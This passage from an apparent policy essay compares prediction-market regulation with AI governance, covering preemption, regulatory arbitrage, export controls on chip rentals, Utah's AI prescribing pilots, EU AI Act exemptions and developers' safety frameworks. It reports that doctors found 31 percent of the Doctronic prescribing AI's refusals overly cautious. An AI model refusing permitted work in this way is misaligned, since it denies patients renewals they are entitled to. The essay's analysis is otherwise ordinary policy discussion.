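Two regulators can also share a subject without trouble. The FTC and the states have enforced similar bans on deceptive practices for decades, and a company can obey both by not deceiving people. Problems arise when one regulator denies the other's authority or when their rules conflict.

If the federal side wins such a dispute but has no rule of its own, nobody is left to regulate. Since 2025, federal law has punished people who publish fake nude images of others without consent, but it does not ban the software that makes them. If xAI wins in Minnesota, that software could be legal in a state that voted to ban it.

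### One national rule or fifty state rules

A developer trains a model once and sells access to it everywhere. An AI company could follow 50 state age limits by checking where its customers live, as an exchange can, but it cannot cheaply train a separate model for Illinois. If two states required incompatible safety training, the developer would have to follow one state's rule and stop selling in the other, or the strictest large state would in effect set the rule for the whole country. An Illinois audit will examine the model that Texans use, although Texans cannot vote for the Illinois legislature. The argument for national uniformity is therefore stronger for rules about the model itself than it was for sports contracts.

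In the CFTC's early years, federal law replaced the states' rules with real supervision. Congress gave farmers and banks a national market in 1974, under a regulator that had to approve every new contract until 2000. State officials also want federal rules for AI. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to set up a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026), but they did not ask to give up their own powers.

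The CFTC's later record supports the states. It proposed to ban sports contracts in 2024, but by 2026, after a change of president, it was defending them in court. Where judges accepted its claim to exclusive authority, a state that disagreed could do nothing. An exclusive AI regulator would be just as exposed to elections, and it would start under an administration that doubts the need for new AI laws. If the regulator did nothing, California's SB 53 could not serve as a fallback.

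The complaint about a patchwork of state laws also has little support so far in frontier safety. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and Illinois used what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". Illinois also barred its cities and counties from regulating AI, so its legislators evidently see the problem with conflicting rules. States disagree far more about gambling, which Utah bans and New Jersey taxes. They may come to disagree about AI too, since three laws are a small sample and only one has taken effect.

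Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for later regulation while the federal debate is stalled. Illinois will add to that evidence, because from 2028 anyone can compare the findings of its audits with what companies disclose without audits. Trahan argues that California's law has not made the country lose its lead in AI, because many of the top companies are still in California. That is weak evidence, since the law has been in force for less than a year and a company that moved to Texas would still have to obey it to serve Californians.

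State experiments teach little unless somebody measures the results, as the continuing dispute over the states' sports betting safeguards shows.

A sensible division would have federal law set the duties for training and testing a model, while states kept their rules on how companies sell it and to whom. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this, since it preserves general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, and protections for minors. It also lets state attorneys general opt in to enforce the federal duties. The Commodity Exchange Act lets states sue many kinds of trader for breaking federal law, but not a licensed exchange. If it let states sue exchanges, New Jersey could have asked a judge to enforce Rule 40.11 against Kalshi without invoking state gambling law.

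Floor preemption would protect the states better than the July bill, but judges would probably have to decide, one provision at a time, which law is more protective. If federal law required reports within 72 hours and covered models that a company uses only internally, while a state required them within 24 hours and covered only released models, neither law would clearly be more protective.

Congress could avoid the CFTC's worst outcome by preempting state law only once a federal replacement is working. The FRONTIER Act gives its new regulator 180 days to write three sets of rules, including the minimum contents of a safety framework. If the bill suspended California's SB 53 only when those rules took effect, the state law would stay in force if the regulator missed the deadline.

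## How AI firms can choose their rules

A company that could fall under either of two sets of rules can often arrange its business to get the lighter one, as Kalshi did with its federal licence. This practice is called regulatory arbitrage. The legal scholar Victor Fleischer defined it more exactly in an article whose abstract appeared in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010). In his account, the parties exploit a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment, changing the deal just enough to cut their regulatory costs while leaving its economics much the same. The 62-cent share in the home team and the equivalent sportsbook bet fit this description closely.

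Regulatory arbitrage does not include breaking the law, as a company does when it smuggles chips. It also does not include making a product safer to escape a strict rule. For example, the FDA is more lenient with a glucose sensor that reads through the skin than with one that pierces it, but a maker that gives up the needle has removed a risk.

Fleischer thinks regulatory arbitrage distorts competition between regulators, shifts costs onto others and undermines the rule of law. Those harms are most serious when the avoided rule was worth keeping. Arbitrage can show that the law treats similar things differently, but not which treatment is wrong. For example, much of the trading in sports contracts came from states without legal online sportsbooks, and someone who thinks Texas should allow sports betting could fairly say that Kalshi exposed a bad law.

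The law professor Elizabeth Pollman asked why companies don't use regulatory arbitrage more often. Her examples in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* include Facebook, which changed its terms to expose less user data to European privacy law, and Uber, which classified its drivers as something other than employees. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019), Fleischer had listed legal, professional, ethical and political constraints, as well as the cost of making the change. Pollman adds public tolerance and the fact that a company that moves abroad for one lenient law also gets that country's other laws and its labour market.

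### The wellness label

Under the FDA's *General Wellness* guidance, updated on 6 January 2026, the agency does not intend to check whether a low-risk product is a medical device if its maker intends it only for general wellness. The maker does not have to register the product, notify the agency before selling it or report injuries. The maker of an app that records sleep, work and exercise may claim that it helps people in "living well with anxiety". The policy would not cover the same app if its maker claimed that it treats an anxiety disorder.

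WHOOP, which makes fitness wristbands, tested the limits of this policy. In July 2025 the FDA sent it a warning letter about a feature that estimated blood pressure. The agency considered the feature a medical device, while WHOOP maintained that it was for wellness. Six months later, the FDA issued new guidance that listed a wristband reporting sleep, pulse and blood pressure as an example of an acceptable wellness product, provided the maker has validated the blood pressure figures.

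The wellness label has disadvantages, and users bear some of them. A wellness wristband may suggest that the wearer see a professional, but it may not name high blood pressure or call a reading abnormal. Someone with a dangerous reading therefore gets a number and a vague suggestion, while a device with FDA clearance could explain the problem much more plainly.

Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA changed its policy. Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026) finds more leeway than in the 2019 version and notes that going straight to market can significantly affect a product's cost and timing. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* says the agency did not rewrite its policy completely. Both are right, because the FDA kept its two-part test but greatly changed how it applies the test to blood pressure.

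The protection is also stronger for some products than for others. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that Congress excluded general health software with no link to disease from the definition of a device. Software that links a healthy lifestyle to a disease, like the anxiety app, is protected only by the FDA's choice not to enforce, which a later FDA could reverse.

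An AI company could use the same label for a chatbot sold for "stress management", which is on the FDA's list of wellness uses. To decide whether a product is low risk, the agency asks whether it pierces the skin, is implanted in the body or uses a technology that could hurt somebody without specific controls. Its examples of risky products are all physical, such as sunlamps, implants and lasers, whereas a chatbot can harm a distressed user through what it writes. The FDA could decide that conversation is a risky technology too, but its examples give companies no reason to expect that.

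The other label, "information only", is harder for a chatbot to use, because the Cures Act exclusion covers only software whose advice doctors can check for themselves. WHOOP relied on the wellness label in a doubtful case, but the evidence so far shows only that chatbot makers could do the same.

### Staying under a threshold

The EU's lowest threshold for a general-purpose AI model is 10^23 training operations. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models above it and another 126 that may be. The harder question was how to treat the many companies that train one of these models further. In preliminary guidelines quoted by PYMNTS, the European Commission called this "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications".

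Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, its duties cover only the modification. The Commission expects and wants most companies to stay below that threshold.

The one-third threshold leaves a gap for the largest models. Suppose a company downloads an open model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train and uses 1.9 × 10^25 more to make it better at hacking. The company stays under the threshold, which is 2 × 10^25 for this model. If it had used the same 1.9 × 10^25 operations to train a new model from scratch, the AI Act would presume that the model posed systemic risk, since that presumption starts at 10^25.

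The gap is narrower than it looks, because the one-third figure is only a rule of thumb. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still pursue the company with the hacking model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the original developer may also have duties. But a developer can avoid them by explicitly excluding the EU market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

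There is no documented case of a company holding a model under a threshold to avoid the rules. The largest developers have little reason to try, because staying below 10^25 operations would leave their models far behind their rivals', which would hurt them much more than complying would. A more likely problem is that models become more capable while the measured quantity stays the same. In November the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times that size. Parameters are a different measure from training compute, and Z.AI had reason to economise anyway because it was short of computing power. Still, a company can make a model more capable while staying under a threshold, without intending to avoid the rules.

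A simpler way to avoid a revenue threshold, like the $500 million in the state laws, is to put the model in a subsidiary with no sales. California's legislators foresaw this, so their law counts the revenue of affiliated companies.

### Renting chips abroad

Choosing rules by location is the best documented route. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rules applied to the chips and their owners. According to guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, published on 31 May, chips for a company headquartered in China need a licence even if they go to a third country (BIS, 2026). But if a Malaysian company bought the same chips and rented them by the hour to the Chinese company, no licence was necessary, and the Chinese company could train the same model.

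Chinese developers used this gap openly. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("Risks are rising for Chinese companies using Southeast Asian computing power"), a Caijing magazine article republished by Wallstreetcn, describes a common compromise: companies train models abroad and run them at home, because running them takes less powerful chips. Contracted data centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to over 2.3 gigawatts, though American and other customers account for some of that. According to Caijing, it remained illegal to hide a customer's real owner behind a shell company or to ship the chips home.

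Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, made the issue urgent. It scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American systems. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining banned chips and of using more of them remotely through a party in Thailand. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that the alleged remote use was legal. BIS had considered rules on remote access but shelved them. In January the House had voted 369–22 to give the agency power over remote access, but the Senate had not acted.

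In early November, Moonshot was reportedly still seeking Nvidia chips held by European cloud companies (Hess (2026), *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Bloomberg also reported that Moonshot had signed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned chips inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan (2026), *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, summarises both sides). If Bloomberg's report is right, someone got those chips into China unlawfully, which is smuggling rather than arbitrage.

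BIS closed the rental gap on 19 November. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows the centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, far fewer than the many thousands that laboratories use to train their largest models.

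A Chinese company could try renting 700 chips in each of ten data centres. The rule counts data centres together if their operators link them to work as one, and unlinked data centres are of little use for training a single large model. Their chips would still work well enough for answering customers' questions, so the rule hinders training models more than using them.

Early signs suggest that it works. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia within days, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that unnamed people familiar with the company expect the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Slower releases could also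 have another cause, because American companies have become better at stopping distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. Their improved defenses had already helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship.

The rule's legal footing is less certain because there are doubts about whether export controls reach remote use. The new rule avoids part of this problem by requiring a license for the chips instead of the rental. Its legal basis is weaker for chips that reached Malaysia lawfully years ago and stayed in the same racks while the customers changed. Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's statements about these earlier arrangements "contestable".

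### Which routes resemble Kalshi's

Other firms, even sportsbooks, quickly followed Kalshi's route because the gain was large and switching was cheap. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of this route with those open to AI firms.

| Route | Gain | Cost of switching | Have others copied it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licence for sports contracts | Customers in every state and no betting tax | Low | Yes, including the sportsbooks |
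| Wellness label | No FDA review before sale | Low, but the company gives up medical claims | Wearables use it; unclear for chatbots |
| Staying under a compute threshold | Fewer duties in the EU | Very high for leading developers, almost nothing for most modifiers | No sign of it |
| Renting chips abroad | Chips that a Chinese company cannot import | Moderate | Yes, widely until November 2026 |

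Renting chips abroad is the closest parallel to event contracts. In both cases, a company used a gap in the law to get something the law otherwise denied it, and regulators knew about the gap for years. Both practices also gained defenders as they grew. Stanciuc expected Nvidia and its competitors to fight any limit on overseas data centres because they sell the chips. Brokers and sportsbooks now have a similar financial interest in event contracts.

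A state that dislikes sports contracts can at least charge Kalshi's founders, but the United States has little power over a company in Beijing, and the Chinese government did not have to cooperate. The United States therefore has to act through the chips, which American law can cover even abroad.

The wellness label could become the closer match to event contracts if the maker of a popular chatbot used it. Changing an advertisement costs far less than buying an exchange, and competitors who had spent years getting FDA clearance for a mental health app would have a strong reason to drop their medical claims and do the same. The main restraint may be public tolerance, as Pollman suggests, since a company that calls its product a wellness aid after a user's death will not get much sympathy from a jury.

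### Closing the gaps

Regulators could define products by what they do. The FDA would then regulate every wristband that reports blood pressure, whatever its maker claims. This would have prevented the WHOOP dispute, but it would also put a hiker's wristband through the same process as a hospital monitor. For AI, the function is often hard to establish in advance. The EU's test for modified models is functional, since it depends on whether capabilities change significantly, but the Commission still added the one-third rule because companies needed something they could calculate. Regulators tend to add a numerical shortcut like this to a functional definition, and companies then plan around it.

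A rule can also be based on the company instead of the product. The November chip rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the chips' location no longer matters. This restricts harmless uses, so BIS had to exempt the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run. Companies can move their headquarters, and Manus, a developer of AI agents that started in China, had moved to Singapore in 2025, before this rule existed. BIS also tells data centres to look into customers' ownership, which helps only if the owners are honest or the data centre is diligent. A rule aimed at large companies will miss a small one that makes a dangerous change to someone else's model.

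Anti-avoidance clauses let officials disregard a step that a company took mainly to escape a rule. American tax law has a general one. A deal must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax saving, and it must have a substantial purpose besides the saving. With a similar power, an AI regulator could ask why a developer had split one training run between two companies. But companies can nearly always produce another purpose, just as exchanges can find somebody who might hedge with a football contract. Honest companies would also find it harder to plan, because decisions would depend on which officials were in office.

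Narrower clauses are more predictable. The EU's guidelines treat later training by the original provider, or by somebody acting for it, as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so a developer cannot use the one-third rule for its own later training. The chip rule's provision on linked data centres works similarly. But such clauses stop only the tricks their drafters thought of. In 2010 Congress told the CFTC to define "swap" to include deals structured to evade the new law. That could catch a bank that disguised a swap as something else, but it did not help with a bet that looked like a swap, presumably because few people then imagined a company wanting the CFTC to regulate it.

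The remaining option is for regulators to cooperate, so that a product leaving one agency's jurisdiction enters another's. The FDA's wellness guidance mentions one such arrangement. Medical devices are generally outside the Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority over consumer products, and the two agencies can consult about which of them has authority over a wellness product. This is useful for a wristband that burns the skin but less useful for a chatbot, since the commission mostly deals with physical goods such as heaters and cots.

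Countries' interests diverge more. Malaysia earns money from data centres, and the United States would like those data centres to turn customers away. BIS has responded with threats instead of a shared rule. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or lose their standing under US export controls, and Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips unless the buyer is American. This pressure can work quickly on a small country that needs the chips, but it also gives that country a reason to look for chips made elsewhere. A negotiated rule would last longer, but even BIS and Congress, the two American bodies that had taken up remote access, had spent most of 2026 without agreeing on one.

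## Temporary permissions and self-certification for AI

The Iowa markets and PredictIt offered event contracts to the public under no-action letters, while Kalshi used self-certification. Utah now gives AI companies temporary permissions much like those letters, and the EU and the largest AI developers rely on forms of self-certification. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of these arrangements.

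### Utah's sandbox

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can set aside a state rule for a company that wants to test an AI product. Lawyers call this a regulatory sandbox. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry also has to sign. For medicine, that is usually the state's licensing division.

The first prescribing pilot is with Doctronic, which signed in October 2025. Under Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. If the AI sees no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The licensing division agreed not to punish the company for unlicensed practice as long as it only renews prescriptions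 this way. The AI may renew about 190 common drugs but may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

Doctors' supervision loosens in three stages. Under the original plan, doctors would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy, check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it reached the pharmacy, and then check 5 to 10 percent of renewals a month. The office has since made the first stage stricter by requiring each group of drugs to reach 250 prescriptions separately, so blood pressure renewals no longer count toward the total for antidepressants. The office also took two drugs off the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

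Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further because the AI diagnoses acne and starts the treatment. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes a questionnaire and a face scan from five angles, which can lead to a prescription in 10 to 15 minutes. Nolla may prescribe only topical treatments, and its system must turn away minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne.

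Two doctors must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, a doctor reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a doctor reviews a tenth of prescriptions each month, along with every case that involves a side effect. To advance, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

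Those targets can show whether the AI usually agrees with doctors, but they are weak evidence about rare harm. A treatment that seriously injured 3 patients in 100 would still have about a 5 percent chance of injuring none of the first 100. That is probably good enough for acne creams, but it would not be for a more dangerous drug.

Doctronic's early results are encouraging but limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed 91 percent of the time. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97 percent of the renewals. The 97 percent figure makes the AI look better because it had two chances to find a doctor who agreed. But doctors also disagree with one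 another, and they thought 31 percent of the AI's refusals were overly cautious. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, so the office has started an independent review.

### The pilots and the CFTC's letters

| | Iowa, 1992–93 | PredictIt, 2014 | Doctronic, 2025 | Nolla Health, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Up to 2,000 traders a market, $500 each | 5,000 traders a contract, $850 each | About 190 drugs; no stated limit on patients in the last stage | Skin treatments for adults; no stated limit on patients in the last stage |
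| Purpose | Research and teaching | Research | Evidence for changing state rules | Evidence for changing state rules |
| Data | Trading data for academics | Trading data for academics | Monthly reports to the state | Monthly and quarterly reports; serious incidents within 24 hours |
| End date | None | None | 12 months from signing, unless extended | 12 months from launch, unless extended |
| Withdrawal | If the facts changed | At the staff's discretion | At any time, for any reason | At any time, for any reason |

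The $850 limit held down the damage PredictIt could do for as long as it ran, but Utah's figures of 250 and 100 patients are thresholds, and a company that passes them all can serve any number of people. Suppose Doctronic's AI then handled 2,000 renewals a month and got four dangerously wrong. Doctors checking a random tenth would miss all four about two times in three, and would have to rely on patients and pharmacists to report the harm. Doctronic must pass those reports to the state. A ceiling on patients in the last stage would be a simple improvement, and the law allows one.

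Utah's end dates for pilots are much better than the CFTC's approach to PredictIt, which ran for eight years before anyone at the agency decided whether it should continue. By then, traders had built up positions and expectations. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) limits a pilot to 12 months, with at most two one-year extensions. After three years, the state must change its rules or let the permission lapse. Doctronic's first year ended in October 2026, and the office had to make a new decision for the pilot to continue.

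The legislature also avoided the problem that the CFTC met in *Clarke*, where the court treated the PredictIt letter as a licence. In Utah, a participant has no "expectation of a property right or license", and the office may end an agreement for any reason. The office can therefore act within hours if patients are getting hurt, but it could also drop a company because of a newspaper story or a competitor's complaint and never explain why. The state could act just as quickly but less arbitrarily if it stopped the AI at once and gave written reasons within, say, two weeks.

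The office also has options short of ending the permission. After a severe adverse event at Nolla, the whole system goes back to full review by doctors. The CFTC's staff could have done something similar in 2022, for example by stopping new PredictIt contracts while letting existing ones run to their end.

PredictIt's website made a staff letter sound like federal approval. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla promises not to imply that the state endorses it, though it may state facts. Even a factual advertisement that Utah authorised the pilot will probably reassure people. The agreement also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service.

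Utah did repeat one of the CFTC's mistakes, which was to leave out other authorities with a stake in the decision. CFTC staff handled the Iowa and PredictIt letters with the applicants and did not involve the states whose gambling laws were at issue. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good reason not to stop the pilot, but it did not excuse leaving the board out. The office now presents proposals to a working group of the board before approving them.

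The letters and the pilots also both leave open whether a product complies with another government's law. The CFTC's staff took no position on state gambling law, and Utah cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission. It probably is a device, because it analyses photographs of the face and gives its recommendation to a patient, and either feature takes software outside the exclusion Congress wrote for doctors' tools. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot. The FDA could later change its mind, as the CFTC did about PredictIt.

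### Article 6 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, among them hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage the risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list escapes these duties if it does not pose a significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to show that the system does one of four things:

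- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human judgment.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment that somebody else will make.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a program that scores job applicants does not qualify for the exemption. A program that copies details from their CVs into a table probably does. A program that sorts the table by years of experience is harder to classify, and the provider makes the first decision, as an exchange does with a new event contract.

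Article 6(4) requires the provider to write down why the system is not high-risk and register it in an EU database before selling it. The provider must also show its reasoning to any national authority that asks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement to save companies paperwork. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, kept it when they amended the Act in 2026. But they postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, so there is no record yet of how honestly providers classify their systems.

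Keeping the register was the right decision. An authority can demand a company's reasoning only if it knows the company has claimed the exemption, and without a register it would learn this mostly from complaints. Rejected job applicants rarely know what software the employer used, so few would complain.

The Act gives national authorities more time than the CFTC's 90 days, since they can examine a system years after its launch. They can then order the provider to comply or withdraw the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But no authority has to look at any filing by a set date. The Commission also missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for guidelines with practical examples, which providers need more than anyone.

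### Developers' own safety frameworks

Kalshi certified that its contracts complied with a statute written by Congress, but the companies that build the most capable AI models judge themselves against standards they write. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. In general, the company names a danger, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes how capable a model would have to be to pose it. It tests each new model for that ability and, if the model has it, adds protections before release. The company's own executives decide whether those protections are good enough.

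These frameworks have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for weapons risks. But a company can rewrite its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable in a race, but it makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on its least careful competitor.

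Under California's SB 53, breaking a published framework can bring penalties, so an empty promise now carries some legal risk. Illinois will also require audits. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with the company's own framework can find broken promises but has no basis for objecting to weak ones. If the company also picks and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Utah has partly addressed this by planning to send new proposals to outside evaluators approved by its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* also includes a product demonstration that officials can attack to look for weaknesses.

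### Seeing, judging and stopping

Self-certification can protect the public only if a regulator can see what the company has filed, judge it before much harm occurs and stop the product. The CFTC can see the filings, but its powers to judge them in time and to stop the product are weak.

An exchange might file the contract on the home team on Monday and start trading it on Tuesday, for a game on Sunday. If the CFTC opens a review on the day of the filing and uses its full 90 days, it decides 12 weeks after the contract has paid out. Reviewing a template for the whole season works only slightly better. The 2026 rule allows ten days to open a review and 90 to finish it, which together cover about 14 of the 18 weeks of professional football's regular season. Trading can continue in the meantime, because the exchange may refuse to suspend it.

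| | Can the regulator see the filing? | Must it judge by a set date? | Can it stop the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event contracts | Yes, one business day before trading | Within 90 days, if it opens a review | Only at the end of the review |
| EU exemption from high-risk rules | A register entry; the reasoning on request | No | Yes, after an evaluation |
| Frontier models under state law | Yes, the published framework and reports | No | No, it can only seek penalties |
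| Utah's pilots | Yes, before signing | No date, but nothing starts until it agrees | Yes, at any time |

A better design would let the regulator suspend a product while reviewing it, but only briefly and with written reasons. If the CFTC had been able to impose a 30-day pause, exchanges would have had to wait a month for a decision on sports contracts as a category, but they would still have had certainty sooner than they did. The regulator also needs enough staff, which neither the CFTC nor Congress seems to have treated as part of the design. The CFTC's workforce shrank as the number of new contracts soared.

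An AI product's certification should lapse when the company changes the product significantly, and the company should have to report the change. Event contracts don't need this rule because their payout terms stay the same until they settle, whereas a developer may retrain a chatbot every few weeks. Utah does this simply by allowing Doctronic and Nolla to do only what their signed proposals describe.

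### The case against prior approval

The obvious alternative is to make companies wait for permission, as exchanges did until 2000. Critics say this is slow and accomplishes little. If the CFTC is right that its economic purpose test never blocked a futures contract, exchanges spent 25 years justifying contracts the agency would have allowed anyway.

Waiting also hurts people. Doctronic's proposal cites a newspaper report that 24 of Utah's 29 counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. The company has an interest in stressing this, but the shortage is real. A patient who runs out of a blood thinner because no doctor is free to renew it may get a clot. A regulator that delayed a good renewal system for a year would be partly responsible for such harm, although probably nobody would blame it.

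But prior approval can improve a product before anyone uses it. Utah's officials told the medical board that the doctors who vetted Doctronic's proposal suggested many substantive changes, and that the pilot includes many of them. Most applicants go through several rounds of revision. None of this would appear in a count of refusals. The CFTC's old test may have worked the same way, with exchanges changing their terms after talking with the staff.

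Requiring approval for everything would still be absurd. The European authorities could not keep up if they had to examine every program that copies CVs into a table, and a mistake in such a program is easy to find and correct. Prior approval makes sense where a mistake would be serious and irreversible.

### Harm that nobody can reverse

Most of the harm from an event contract is financial. If the CFTC had found in 2025 that sports contracts were contrary to the public interest, a court could have ordered refunds using the exchanges' records of who had paid what to whom. Refunds would not have undone all the harm, because losing money can ruin a person's life, especially a problem gambler's.

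Some AI products can do damage that a refund can't repair. The Utah office's rule is that the harder a harm is to undo, the less willing it is to test the product, but its drug list doesn't follow this rule consistently. The list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause fatal bleeding if the AI overlooks another medicine the patient takes. The office could reply that missing a dose is also dangerous, but that is a reason for doctors to keep checking these drugs for longer than they check allergy tablets. The office can arrange this because it groups the drugs for review.

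For the most capable models, it matters whether the developer keeps control after release. Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 because customers could use them only through the company. If a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may have copies by the next morning, and no regulator can get them back. A next-day listing rule would be tolerable for models that stay under the developer's control if officials could order a suspension, but when a developer plans to publish the weights, any review has to come first.

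The rules also have to cover what happens when the reviewer misses the deadline. Event contracts stay on the market in that case, which is reasonable when they expire within days. For model weights that could help people build weapons, the safer default is to delay release until the reviewer decides. An understaffed or hostile office could then block a model just by ignoring it, so the developer would need a quick route to a judge who could order the office to decide.
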